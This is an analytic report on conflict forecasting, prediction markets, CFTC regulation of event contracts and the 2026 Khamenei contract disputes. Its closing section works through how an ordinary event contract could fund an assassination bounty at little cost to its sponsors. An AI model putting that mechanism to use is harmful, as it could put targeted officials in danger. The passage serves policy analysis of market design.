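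*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes the project's main experiment, which compared polls with markets. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two ten-month seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to trade in a market that ranked traders by earnings, to answer polls alone, or to answer polls in teams of up to 15. The project's best performers, the "superforecasters", worked separately and took no part.

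In both seasons the market was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate before, then recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions, when there is most time to act on a warning.

The lead over the market was modest. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, the study's lead author, put the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. A forecaster who always gives 70% to the outcome that occurs earns a Brier score of 0.09, and cutting that score by 10 to 20% is equivalent to giving 72 or 73% instead. The result shows that people can match or slightly beat a market without betting, but not that markets are bad.

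Penn Today reported a larger number, saying that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a common misconception. The project's best pooling method did beat the classified market, but partly because it combined forecasts better than a thinly traded market did. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts did on theirs. So either secret information helped little on these questions, or the analysts' market was too thinly traded to reflect it.

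### How well public markets forecast conflict

Atanasov acknowledged that the tournament's market might have performed better with large real-money stakes and thousands of traders instead of hundreds. Polymarket has since had both. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined all 1.24 billion trades made there up to September 2026.

Fan and colleagues first explain why Polymarket's advertised accuracy, about 90% a month before settlement, is a poor measure of how well it warns of events. About three quarters of its yes-or-no contracts settle as "no", so a market with low prices can look accurate while missing many of the events that do happen. They therefore collected 208 unscheduled events that did happen, including strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and diplomatic talks, and dated each by the first qualifying report on the web. One day before that report, the price was at least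 50% for only 56% of the events that had a contract trading, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance. The median price a day ahead was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, but 32% for military strikes and for ceasefires.

A price of 32% before a strike isn't necessarily a mistake, because events with a 32% chance sometimes happen and attackers try to hide their plans. But anyone waiting for the price to pass 50% would have had no warning of most strikes.

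Much of the difficulty is about dates. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, and the prices together show when traders expect the event. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, and one on a strike by 31 December at 75 cents. Traders therefore thought a strike that year was likely, but that if it came, the chance of its coming by 28 February was only 0.20/0.75, or 27%. One way to score a forecast is to take the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that each halving of the probability costs one point, or "bit". With just these two contracts, the score splits neatly:

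log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27
−2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

Traders lost 0.4 bits through doubt about whether there would be a strike and 1.9 bits through doubt about its date. Fan and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for 282 sets of deadlines over many days. They found that prices added 0.25 bits of information a day about whether an event would happen, compared with knowing how often such events happen. Prices added 0.04 bits a day about when it would happen, compared with assuming that every day was equally likely. About an eighth of the information in prices was therefore about timing, and that share is uncertain because the margin of error on the 0.04 includes zero.

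The prices were still somewhat useful as warnings. An event followed within seven days in only 3.9% of cases. When Fan and colleagues combined the prices for all the deadlines and set the alarm to catch half of the events, 26.5% of the alarms were right, nearly seven times the background rate. An aid agency could reasonably check its stocks after a warning that is wrong about three times in four, but such a warning would hardly justify a government going to war.

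Fan and colleagues found no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warnings, after allowing for the type of event and the deadline. They also found that recent purchases by large accounts, new accounts or accounts with a record of good timing did not improve on the price alone. Some of those traders may have been insiders, but if so, their knowledge was already in the price or was too rare to matter across hundreds of questions.

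### How much accuracy needs public trading or real money

On this evidence, betting with real money probably does little to improve forecasts. A market that used points instead of money did about as well as experienced analysts and better than their written reports. Polls in which participants' pay didn't depend on the outcome did slightly better than a market. Public trading with real money has produced useful prices on conflict, but its record on strikes gives no reason to think it has overcome the limits of the other methods.

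*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, compares the company's superforecasters with Polymarket on central-bank decisions, where the market does best. The superforecasters' average score was 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159, about 15% lower. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the gap is similar to the experiment's. Hypermind, a much smaller market, reports accuracy on par with Polymarket and Kalshi after about a million trades in 12 years, which also suggests that a market doesn't need billions of trades (Servan-Schreiber 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*).

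None of these studies ran a direct test by randomly assigning people to bet real money on wars, and Fan and colleagues did not put the same questions to a poll. They also excluded domestic politics, so their results don't cover coups. The nearest evidence on coups is the tournament's questions about leaders losing power. Money could still matter for rare events that only a few people know about, because it gives those people a reason to trade.

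Analysts can gain some accuracy without a crowd. Adi Rao, a researcher at the University of California, argues in *Revenge of the Experts* (2026) that forecasters should begin with how often past crises turned violent. Since 1945, 17% of international crises have reached full-scale war. Crises that opened with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that opened with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation. An analyst can look up these rates in an afternoon, and they might have helped traders on the classified market, who often set prices too high.

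### Why the classified market closed

The ICPM needed an agency to take it over from the researchers. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. The funding ran out in 2020. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market.

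They interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics: analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers weren't interested, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst had assumed the traders were bored colleagues without "an actual job". Another official said most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

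Defenders of crowd forecasting often point to the stakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research institute, who reckons that one percentage point of extra accuracy on decisions as costly as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would be worth tens of billions of dollars. He may well be right, but a forecast saves money only if it changes somebody's decision, and the ICPM's forecasts rarely reached anyone who could make such decisions.

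### What secrecy costs

Only people with clearances can trade in a classified market, which left the ICPM with a few hundred regular traders. Of the 18 interviewees who gave a view on where future platforms should run, nine wanted only an unclassified one, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. All supported inviting allies, though one noted that this would probably require an unclassified system.

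Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the record. Anyone can look up Polymarket's price from the day before a strike on Iran. For the ICPM, which ran for ten years, the public has Stastny and Lehner's study of 99 questions, whose wording is secret. Aid agencies and shipping companies, which might have used the forecasts, never saw them.

Analysts may also hesitate to bet against the agency's official view if their managers can see the trades. The interviews give more evidence of a related fear, that the numbers would create a record of who had been wrong. One official thought that mid-level managers would be "very apprehensive" about this. Another called crowdsourcing disruptive because it gives a junior analyst's forecast the same weight as a senior analyst's.

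Supporters of in-house markets see that last feature as an advantage. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that such markets let people challenge their superiors by betting against them and let agencies pool what they know without revealing their sources. An analyst with a secret report can trade on it, and colleagues in other agencies or countries see only the price. A closed market also answers several of the objections to PAM, because outsiders cannot push the price to create a false calm, and a foreign leader such as the king of Jordan cannot see the odds of his overthrow.

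But the lack of reasoning that protects the sources also makes the price hard to use. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that readers struggled with probabilities given without an explanation. Written reports supply the reasoning, which is sometimes more useful than the conclusion. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers moved their own forecasts away from the report's after reading it in 37 cases, and the new forecast was more accurate in 32 of them. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to forecast what will happen and reports to explain why.

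## The American public-interest test for event contracts, 2010–2026

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC power over which events Americans could bet on. The provision, known as the Special Rule, is part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that reformed US finance after the 2008 crisis. The CFTC first turned it into a flat ban, under which an exchange broke a rule by listing a contract on a war. The agency now decides case by case, so an exchange that lists such a contract risks only an objection from the CFTC.

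### The words of the Special Rule

The Special Rule is section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US derivatives. It applies when an exchange lists an event contract. It allows the CFTC, without obliging it, to find a contract "contrary to the public interest" when the contract involves one of these:

- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
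- war
- gaming
- other similar activity that the CFTC has found, by regulation, to be contrary to the public interest

Once the CFTC makes that finding, no exchange or clearing house registered with it may offer the contract.

The CFTC therefore has to decide whether the contract involves an enumerated activity and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. A contract on the Super Bowl could involve gaming and still be legal. The Special Rule might not cover a contract on a famine, even if nearly everyone found it disgusting, because famine isn't on the list. The same is true of an earthquake, or of an AI disaster that involved no crime or attack. The CFTC could add similar activities by regulation, but by June 2026 it had never done so.

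Congress defined neither "involve" nor "contrary to the public interest", and most of the disputes since 2010 have been about what those words mean.

### The economic purpose test

An earlier public-interest test applied from 1974 to 2000, when an exchange that wanted to list a futures contract had to show that the contract would not be contrary to the public interest. The House had wanted exchanges to show that businesses could use each contract to hedge or to discover prices. The Senate preferred the broader public-interest wording, and the two chambers agreed that it included the House's requirement, which became known as the economic purpose test. In 1975 the CFTC told exchanges that businesses should be likely to use a contract for these purposes more than occasionally.

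The economic-purpose test was fairly easy to pass. By its own account, the CFTC never prohibited a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose. It approved futures on a stock index in 1982, consumer prices in 1985, catastrophe insurance in 1992 and the temperature in Atlanta in 1999.

Congress repealed the requirement in 2000 and let exchanges "self-certify" their contracts. An exchange now tells the CFTC that a contract complies with the law and can open trading on the next business day. Exchanges used to have to show that a contract was acceptable, but now the CFTC has to find a reason to stop it.

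The only recorded discussion of whether Congress was bringing back the economic purpose test in 2010 is a short exchange on the Senate floor on 15 July between Dianne Feinstein and the provision's author, Blanche Lincoln. Feinstein wanted the CFTC to be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Lincoln said the aim was to prevent markets that "would allow citizens to profit from devastating events" and to stop gambling through futures. She gave the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament as examples of events on which contracts would serve no real commercial purpose. The senators agreed that the CFTC would also be able to stop contracts on terrorism and war.

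The CFTC now gives this conversation little weight. It argues that the two senators were talking about different kinds of contract, that courts rarely rely on floor speeches, and that Congress knew about the old test and left it out. These are fair points about football, but they matter less for war, where nothing in the record suggests that anyone wanted a lenient rule. In April 2026 Lincoln, who by then thought that the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value", still wrote to the CFTC that some contracts "genuinely should be prohibited", including those on specific acts of terrorism, named assassinations and military operations.

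Congress's treatment of film futures is the best evidence for the CFTC's current reading. In June 2010 the CFTC approved futures on the opening-weekend box-office receipts of the film *Takers*. A month later, in the same Act that contains the Special Rule, Congress banned futures on box-office receipts outright. In the Special Rule, it wrote only that the CFTC "may" find contracts on war contrary to the public interest.

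### The flat ban of 2011

In 2011 the CFTC adopted Rule 40.11 to put the Special Rule into effect. Under Rule 40.11, an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references terrorism, assassination, war, gaming" or unlawful activity (eCFR). The rule went further than the statute by banning contracts that only mentioned war, for example, and by not requiring any finding about the public interest. According to the law firm Cahill, the CFTC never defined the five activities, so nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute.

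Rule 40.11 also let the CFTC open a 90-day review of any contract that "may involve" one of the activities. The CFTC had to ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, and had to end the review with an order approving or disapproving the contract.

In June 2026 the CFTC argued that it had always applied the rule as a discretionary review, never as an automatic ban. The 2011 release gives some support to both readings. In it, the CFTC wrote that it had decided to prohibit contracts on the enumerated activities, but also that it would consider individual submissions case by case. Still, few lawyers advising an exchange in 2012 would have taken "shall not list" to mean that the exchange could propose a contract on an assassination.

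### The election cases

The exchanges didn't test the ban on war or terrorism. They tested the ban on gaming, and mostly with elections.

Nadex, a Chicago exchange, filed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress and who would win the 2012 presidential election. The CFTC prohibited them in April 2012. It reasoned that betting on an election was gambling, that nobody could predict an election's economic effects well enough to hedge with such a contract, and that the contracts could damage the integrity of elections. It also held that Congress had meant to revive the economic purpose test, a position the CFTC rejected in 2026.

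In December 2020 another exchange, ErisX, filed contracts on National Football League games. It planned to limit trading to certain large investors with a business connection to the games, such as bookmakers offsetting their risk. ErisX withdrew the filing one day before the 90-day review ended, and a commissioner later revealed that staff had drafted an order prohibiting the contracts.

In June 2023 Kalshi filed contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC prohibited them that September, finding that they involved both gaming and activity unlawful under state law, since many states ban betting on elections. It asked whether a contract "considered as a whole" involved an enumerated activity, which let it count the act of buying the contract as well as the event on which it paid. The CFTC also thought the contracts were poor hedges, because they paid all or nothing and only once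 every two years.

Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favor. She found that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so she did not have to consider the public interest. The CFTC appealed but dropped the case in May 2025, after a change of administration (Mayer Brown, 2026).

By June 2026, the orders against Nadex and Kalshi were the only two the CFTC had issued under the Special Rule. Neither dealt with terrorism, assassination or war, so no court had considered how the CFTC may treat contracts on those subjects. Judge Cobb's ruling would be little help to an exchange wanting to list a contract on an invasion, because the dispute was about whether an election counts as gaming, and an invasion clearly counts as war. The closest precedent is a 2014 letter in which CFTC staff agreed not to act against PredictIt, a small non-profit market, if it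 limited itself to economic indicators and political questions "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination".

### From a ban to a test

In May 2024, four months before the Kalshi ruling, the CFTC proposed to make the ban explicit. The proposal would have made any contract involving an enumerated activity automatically contrary to the public interest (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). The CFTC withdrew it in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig, citing its disputes with states that were trying to regulate event contracts themselves.

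The replacement, which the CFTC proposed in June 2026, would move from a broad prohibition to individual decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). The CFTC's main argument is that Congress said it "may" decide that a contract on war is contrary to the public interest, so it must also be able to decide that one isn't, and a flat ban would remove that choice.

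The CFTC designed the new rule mostly for sports contracts. Gayed, citing the final rule, reports that customers traded about $6 billion of these contracts from 1.55 million accounts in December 2025. Contracts on wars and attacks are a small part of event-contract trading, but they fall under the same procedure.

### The final rule of 4 December 2026

The final rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (release 9334-26), rewrites Rule 40.11 and adds Appendix F to the CFTC's regulations.

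It defines "involve" only by how a contract settles. A contract involves an enumerated activity if its payout depends on whether something happens in that activity, how far it goes, or some contingency within it. Contracts on whether one country will invade another or how many soldiers will die therefore involve war. A contract that merely mentions a war no longer qualifies, although it would have under the 2011 rule's phrase "relates to, or references."

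If a contract does involve an enumerated activity, the CFTC weighs several factors together, which EconoTimes lists:

- whether people could use the contract for hedging or price discovery
- whether its features make honest settlement difficult
- how easily traders could manipulate it or disrupt the market
- whether people could exploit confidential information
- how much strain it would put on the exchange's compliance systems

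Cross reports in *CFTC's Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps* that the CFTC, in its June proposal, also considered national security, moral hazard (roughly, a perverse incentive) and privacy for contracts on war, terrorism and assassination.

No category fails automatically, but the CFTC expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. An exchange could still argue that its contract is an exception. A contract with an obvious commercial use, such as the one on the closure of a strait, would have the best chance.

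The review follows a timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 10 after listing | The CFTC must have opened a review |
| Day 15 | The CFTC must have sent the exchange its concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply, offering changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | The CFTC's Director of Market Oversight may recommend a decision, if the General Counsel agrees |
| Day 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
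| Day 90 | The Commission may issue a final order |

The CFTC can extend the review only if the exchange requests or agrees to it. An exchange can go on offering the contract if the review ends without a decision. The 2011 rule, by contrast, required the Commission to issue an order either approving or prohibiting the contract.

The 2011 rule and its flat ban remain in force until the new rule takes effect, 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC still had technical corrections to make before publishing the new rule, so it cannot take effect before 2 February 2027.

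### Four sample contracts

Applying the test to particular contracts shows how much depends on their wording.

**An attack in a named city.** Suppose a contract pays $1 if terrorists attack Chicago before 31 December. It clearly involves enumerated activities, because the payout depends on an act of terrorism, which is also a crime. Hotels and event organisers might want to hedge the risk, but most of the other factors count against the contract. One person could cause the attack, plotters would know things that other traders don't, and settlement could be slow and disputed because investigators may take months to establish whether a killer had a political motive. The contract would almost certainly fail the public-interest test.

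A contract that pays if two countries at war agree a ceasefire by 31 March probably involves war under the new definition. An exchange could argue that the payout depends on diplomacy, but a ceasefire is hard to describe except as an event within a war. The public-interest question is harder. Grain traders, shipping firms and aid agencies have good reasons to care about the date, and a bet on peace sounds much less sinister than a bet on an attack. But a "no" position is a bet that the fighting will continue. A negotiator who held one could profit by delaying a signature for a week, and negotiators know the state of the talks before anyone else does. The market may not provide much useful information either, since Fan and colleagues found that Polymarket's prices gave little warning of ceasefires. The contract would probably fail the test, but it is a better candidate for an exception than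 the attack contract.

A contract that pays if oil closes above $100 on a particular Friday does not involve war, even if everyone buying it expects an air strike that week, because the payout depends only on a price. The CFTC could not use the Special Rule against it, because the Act's definition of an event excludes a change in the price of an ordinary commodity such as oil. A contract that pays if oil closes above $100 within a week of an American strike on Iran, and refunds the stake if there is no strike, probably does involve war, because its payout depends partly on an act of war. This second contract is also more useful, because it would separate the effect of a strike on oil from the chance that a strike will happen. PAM's designers wanted prices of this kind.

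An official who knew the date of the strike could profit from either version of the contract or from ordinary oil futures. The public-interest test does not apply to oil futures, where the bet would be easiest to hide.

A contract might pay if a country's defence minister leaves office by 30 June for any reason. Ministers usually leave because they resign, lose an election or get sacked, and none of these is an enumerated activity. *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* reports that the CFTC's June proposal treated elections as contests, not gaming. So the contract would probably escape review, even though it would also pay if somebody murdered the minister.

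The incentive to commit the murder would be nearly as strong as if the contract were about the murder itself. Suppose the minister has a 20% chance of leaving for ordinary reasons and almost no chance of being killed. Killing the minister would raise the value of each "yes" by about 80 cents, compared with nearly a dollar for a contract that paid only on assassination. A plotter would also need more money to buy the contract on the minister's departure. By defining "involve" in terms of settlement, the CFTC has sharply distinguished two contracts that give a killer similar reasons to act. Its older approach of considering the contract as a whole would have left it more room to object, but would also have let it object to almost anything.

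An exchange can remove this incentive by refunding stakes if the official dies, but refunds create other problems, as happened in 2026 with contracts on Iran's supreme leader.

### Trading before the review

The most serious complaint is that trading can start before anyone at the CFTC has looked at the contract. Ilya Beylin, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told Cross that the old approach was "wiser" because the CFTC told the industry in advance not to list these contracts. Under the new approach, an exchange can list a contract on a war and keep it open for trading until the CFTC orders a halt.

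The CFTC acknowledged in June that people would probably trade some contracts before it found them contrary to the public interest, and called this the inevitable result of the statute. It can ask an exchange to suspend trading during the review, and it expects some exchanges to agree, but the law doesn't require them to. If the CFTC later prohibits the contract, traders have their positions closed out.

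This answer works tolerably well for a year-long contract, but not for the short contracts that traders like to buy in a crisis. If a US exchange listed a seven-day contract on an air strike under the new rule, the contract would expire three days before the CFTC's deadline for opening a review. By the deadline, the winners, including any insiders, would already have their money, and no positions would be left to close.

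The CFTC also overstates its case when it calls the problem inevitable. Beylin considers the agency's interpretation of the statute reasonable but far from the only defensible one. The text partly supports Beylin, because the last item on the list lets the CFTC decide "by rule or regulation" that a whole type of activity is contrary to the public interest. It would be odd if the CFTC could do that for activities that resemble terrorism but not for terrorism itself. The CFTC could respond that Congress mentioned regulations only for the unnamed activities and must have meant something different for the named ones. A court would have to decide, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

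The danger is smaller than it looks for the worst contracts, partly because the CFTC has a faster tool. An exchange has to certify that a contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation. If the CFTC thinks the certification is false, it can begin proceedings and halt the listing during them. A contract on the assassination of a named person is about as open to manipulation as a contract can be, because a single trader could settle it by killing that person. Beylin also thinks that ten days is enough time for staff to flag a terrorism contract, but probably not to build a case against a sports contract, which is harder.

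Beylin says that the CFTC stopped enforcing the flat ban once exchanges were listing football contracts. A ban that the regulator doesn't enforce has little advantage over a test that it applies, except that a later commission could start enforcing the ban as soon as it took office.

### How far the CFTC has tied its own hands

A second group of critics says the CFTC has made it harder for itself to act, even when it wants to. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Commodity Exchange Act and creating red tape for themselves. Beylin told Cross that the timetable puts "a thumb on the scale in favor of the exchanges".

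The timetable does seem to favour exchanges. The CFTC has ten days to notice a contract and open a review, which can't last longer than 90 days without the exchange's consent. If US exchanges kept listing contracts at the 2025 rate of about 1,600 a year, staff would have to sift through about 44 new ones in every ten-day window, and the rate is rising. The proposed procedure described by Holland & Knight (2026) also requires the CFTC to set out its findings in writing before it can prohibit a contract. If the CFTC doesn't act, the exchange can keep the contract listed.

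The CFTC replies that it is following the statute, and that published factors will lead exchanges to drop doubtful contracts before filing them, leaving fewer to review. Selig called the rule "a durable, transparent framework". Melinda Roth, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, told Cross that the detailed definitions might be an attempt to protect the policy from a change of administration. The rule may well be durable, because a future commission that wanted to restore the flat ban would have to repeat the whole rulemaking process and explain to a court why its predecessor had misread the law.

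For wars and attacks, the loss of discretion matters mainly in borderline cases, because the CFTC has announced that it expects to reject contracts that settle directly on them. An exchange that lists one is likely to trigger a review. The loss matters more for contracts like the one on the departing minister, which fall outside the narrow definition of "involve" and so never reach the public-interest test. Members of Congress have introduced bills to ban bets on death and war outright, which would take the decision away from the CFTC.

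### Exchanges outside the CFTC's reach

The Special Rule applies only to exchanges and clearing houses registered with the CFTC. It doesn't cover Polymarket's offshore exchange, which has carried many of the largest markets on strikes and ceasefires. An offshore exchange can still offer a contract that the CFTC has rejected.

The CFTC holds that any market offering event contracts to the American public has to register. An unregistered exchange that takes American customers is already breaking the law, and the remedy is to enforce the registration requirement. This is correct, but enforcement doesn't help with foreign customers, or with Americans who hide their location well enough to trade anyway.

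The domestic rule still does some good, because keeping most Americans and their money out of a market on an attack reduces what a plotter could win. It does much less to limit the spread of prices, since anyone in Washington can read an offshore price and news organisations can report it. The price might be less accurate with fewer traders, but it could still alarm depositors or warn a target. The rule also does not affect anyone who forecasts without betting, whether by running a poll or by asking an AI.

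### Whether offence counts

The CFTC's published factors don't include offence or public morale. A commissioner who wanted to block a contract because soldiers' families would find it vile would have to give another reason, perhaps that bets on American casualties damage national security. Wyden and Dorgan's strongest feeling about PAM in 2003, that betting on terrorism was simply wrong, would carry no weight of its own under the test.

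The law's history, however, suggests a moral purpose more than a concern for market integrity. Senator Lincoln wanted to stop people from profiting from devastating events. The CFTC's proposal dismissed most of what the senators said as a poor guide to the statute, but its own objection to people profiting from an assassination sounds like disgust.

The CFTC also considers harms to outsiders more readily for some contracts than for others. Beylin's main criticism is that for mainstream sport the agency looked only at threats to the market, such as insider trading and match-fixing, and ignored the harm that gambling does to people. For war, terrorism, assassination and injuries to players, it also considered security, privacy and the temptation to cause harm. The CFTC expects to reject four kinds of sports contract, including those on injuries and referees' decisions. One person could decide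 the outcome of these contracts, as with a contract on an assassination.

A contract on the total number of soldiers killed in a large war next month would help show whether offence matters in practice. Hardly any trader could change that number much, so the perverse incentive would be weak. Aid agencies and arms makers would learn something from the price, and some could use the contract as a hedge. Armies know their own losses first and have reasons to lie about them, so insider trading and settlement would both be problems. But exchanges already list contracts on company earnings and government statistics, which insiders also know in advance, and the usual response is to bar those insiders from trading. The CFTC would probably still reject the contract because it settles directly on war. It would have to explain in its written findings why barring soldiers and officials from trading was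 not enough.

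## Bets on a leader's death: the Khamenei contracts of 2026

The departing defence minister in the last section was hypothetical, but the same problem had already arisen with a real leader. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Kalshi and Polymarket had contracts open on whether he would be "out" by various dates. Polymarket counted his death as a "yes" and paid $1 a contract. Kalshi paid 2 cents a contract to people who had held much the same position overnight.

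### What the contracts covered

Kalshi called its contracts "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" and gave each one a deadline. In mid-February, a page of the same name from Solflare, a crypto wallet, showed their prices as 6% for the 1 March deadline, 17% for 1 April and 32% for 1 July.

Anyone who read only the contract's title would expect to be paid if Khamenei died, because "leaves office" includes death unless the terms exclude it. Kalshi's terms excluded it. If Khamenei left "solely because" he had died, Kalshi would settle at the last price before his death, and a committee could choose another price if that one seemed unfair.

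Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that US-regulated exchanges may not list contracts that settle directly on a death. The law is less clear, since it names assassination and war but not death, as Rep. Levin's office (2026) pointed out in *Rep. Levin & Sen. Schiff Introduce New Bicameral Legislation*. Polymarket didn't face this restriction because it ran its contracts on its offshore site.

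The exclusion removed most of what the contract's title seemed to cover, because Khamenei was 86 and held his post for life. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, can dismiss a leader but has never done so.

Many of Kalshi's traders probably ignored the clause excluding Khamenei's death. In early January, during nationwide protests, Polymarket's traders gave a 34% chance that he would be gone by 30 June, according to IntelliNews' *Polymarket market shows 34% chance of Khamenei leaving Iran leadership by June* (2026). In mid-February, Kalshi's price for almost the same deadline was 32%. The prices are six weeks apart, so the comparison is rough, but a one-in-three chance that he would leave office alive within five months is hard to believe.

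Traders on both sites also failed to predict the date. The night before the strikes, they put the chance that Khamenei would be out by the end of February at 2% on Kalshi and 1% on Polymarket, according to the newsletter article *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. That fits Fan and colleagues' finding that Polymarket's prices carry little information about timing.

### The payout dispute

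The first strike came at 1:14 am New York time. Unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death circulated all morning, while Kalshi kept the contracts as the featured market on its site and app. It clarified the rules twice and paused trading only in the afternoon. By then people had traded about $20 million that day, on top of just over $30 million earlier. The terms had already fixed the value of a "yes" with the nearest deadline, so anyone who paid more than 2 cents for one overpaid.

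Mansour announced the settlement that evening. Kalshi would pay positions opened before the death at the last price before 1:14 am, reimburse people who had bought later at higher prices, and refund all fees. "Not a single user will lose a dollar on this market," Mansour wrote. This was not quite true, since someone who had bought 10,000 contracts at 6 cents in mid-February had spent $600 and got back $200. That was an ordinary trading loss, because the price had fallen by the Friday. The same contracts would have paid $10,000 if death had counted. Mansour apologised to users early on Sunday, according to DL News.

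Traders sued Kalshi in federal court the following Thursday, accusing it of using a "death carveout" to avoid paying (Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*). The law firm Lieff Cabraser also began investigating whether Kalshi's marketing and settlement were deceptive (*Kalshi "Khamenei Out" Investigation*), but the firm makes its living from such cases, so its interest proves little. The claim that Kalshi broke its own contract looks weak, because the clause was on the contract's page weeks before the strikes. The complaint about marketing is stronger. Kalshi chose a title that suggested Khamenei's death would count, although the terms said otherwise, and it kept promoting the contracts after reports of his death. The refunds reduce what Saturday's buyers can claim but do nothing for people who had bought earlier because of the title.

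Kalshi responded on 2 March by extending the clause to its whole exchange, amending its rulebook in a CFTC filing to authorise settlement at the last price before a death (DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*).

Polymarket's settlement was simpler but still delayed. Traders had wagered more than $115 million on its contract for 28 February, and as of 3 March it had paid neither side because they were arguing about the timeline of the attack (Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026)). Including death in a contract avoids a dispute over whether it counts, but the exchange then has to establish when a man died in a country under bombardment.

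### Three ways to write death out

An exchange that doesn't want to pay people for a death can write the contract so that death doesn't count, settle at the last price before the death, or refuse to list the question. The first two options produce different prices and incentives. Suppose a leader has a 6% chance of leaving office alive before the deadline and a 10% chance of dying in office before then.

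| Terms | A "yes" pays on death | Fair price of a "yes" | What a killing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death counts as leaving | $1 | 16 cents | 84 cents to each "yes" |
| Death excluded, so the contract settles "no" | Nothing | 6 cents | 6 cents to each "no" |
| Last price before death | About 6.7 cents | About 6.7 cents | Nothing to either side |

The price in the bottom row follows from a small equation. If a is the chance of leaving alive, d the chance of dying first and p the price, then a "yes" is worth $1 with probability a and roughly p with probability d, so

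p = a + dp, which gives p = a/(1 − d).

With these numbers, the price is 0.06/0.90, or 6.7%. This is the chance that the leader would leave office if he didn't die first, which is sensible to forecast but not what most people would take the contract's title to mean.

**Excluding death** is the easiest to explain. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* suggests putting "Via Means Other Than Death" in the contract's title. But this gives traders who hold "no" a motive to kill the leader. If a president has an 80% chance of resigning by June, a "no" is worth 20 cents, and killing the president before the resignation would make it worth $1.

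In theory, settling at the last price removes both motives, but a plotter could buy cheaply and then bid the price up just before the attack to set the final figure. Kalshi's committee could refuse to use that figure, but traders would then depend on its judgement. A plotter could also buy before the attack and sell to people who hadn't read the terms. Many people were buying on 28 February, and Mansour did not mention reversing their purchases in his statement, so anyone who sold to them may well have kept the profit while Kalshi covered the buyers' losses. The clause works only if the exchange halts trading at the first credible report.

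Neither method handles violent coups well. If soldiers depose a leader on Monday and shoot him on Tuesday, he did not leave office "solely because" he died, so "yes" contracts pay in full.

**Not listing the question** means giving up any forecast of a resignation or a peaceful coup. Mansour argued that leadership changes in Iran affect oil prices and national security, and that autocrats sometimes leave office alive, as Maduro had just done in Venezuela. That is a good reason to list contracts on prime ministers and chief executives, who usually leave alive, if the contracts have a last-price clause and a clear title. It is a poor reason to list contracts on an 86-year-old with a job for life, because excluding death leaves only a forecast of something unlikely, and the buyers think they are betting on something else.

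### Whether such a contract is a bounty

Two weeks after the strikes, the crypto news site Protos called Polymarket's remaining Iran contracts "assassination markets" (beSpacific's *Polymarket hosts a future hellscape* (2026)). One was a bet on who would lead Iran at the end of 2026, so anyone who had bet on a rival would gain if the current leader died.

Jim Bell, an American engineer, set out the idea in a mid-1990s essay called "Assassination Politics". He proposed an organisation that would collect anonymous digital cash in a pool for each hated official and pay the pool to whoever correctly "predicted" the date of the official's death. The killer would be the person most likely to get the date right. If one American in a thousand gave a dollar, the pool would be about $250,000. Bell hoped this would frighten officials out of abusing their power.

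An ordinary event contract can do the same job. The people who want someone dead buy "no" contracts, betting that the target will survive. If they spend $250,000 at 95 cents a contract, whoever takes the other side pays about $13,000 and makes $250,000 if the target dies. If the target lives, the sponsors get their money back with a small profit, so the bounty costs them almost nothing unless the target dies.

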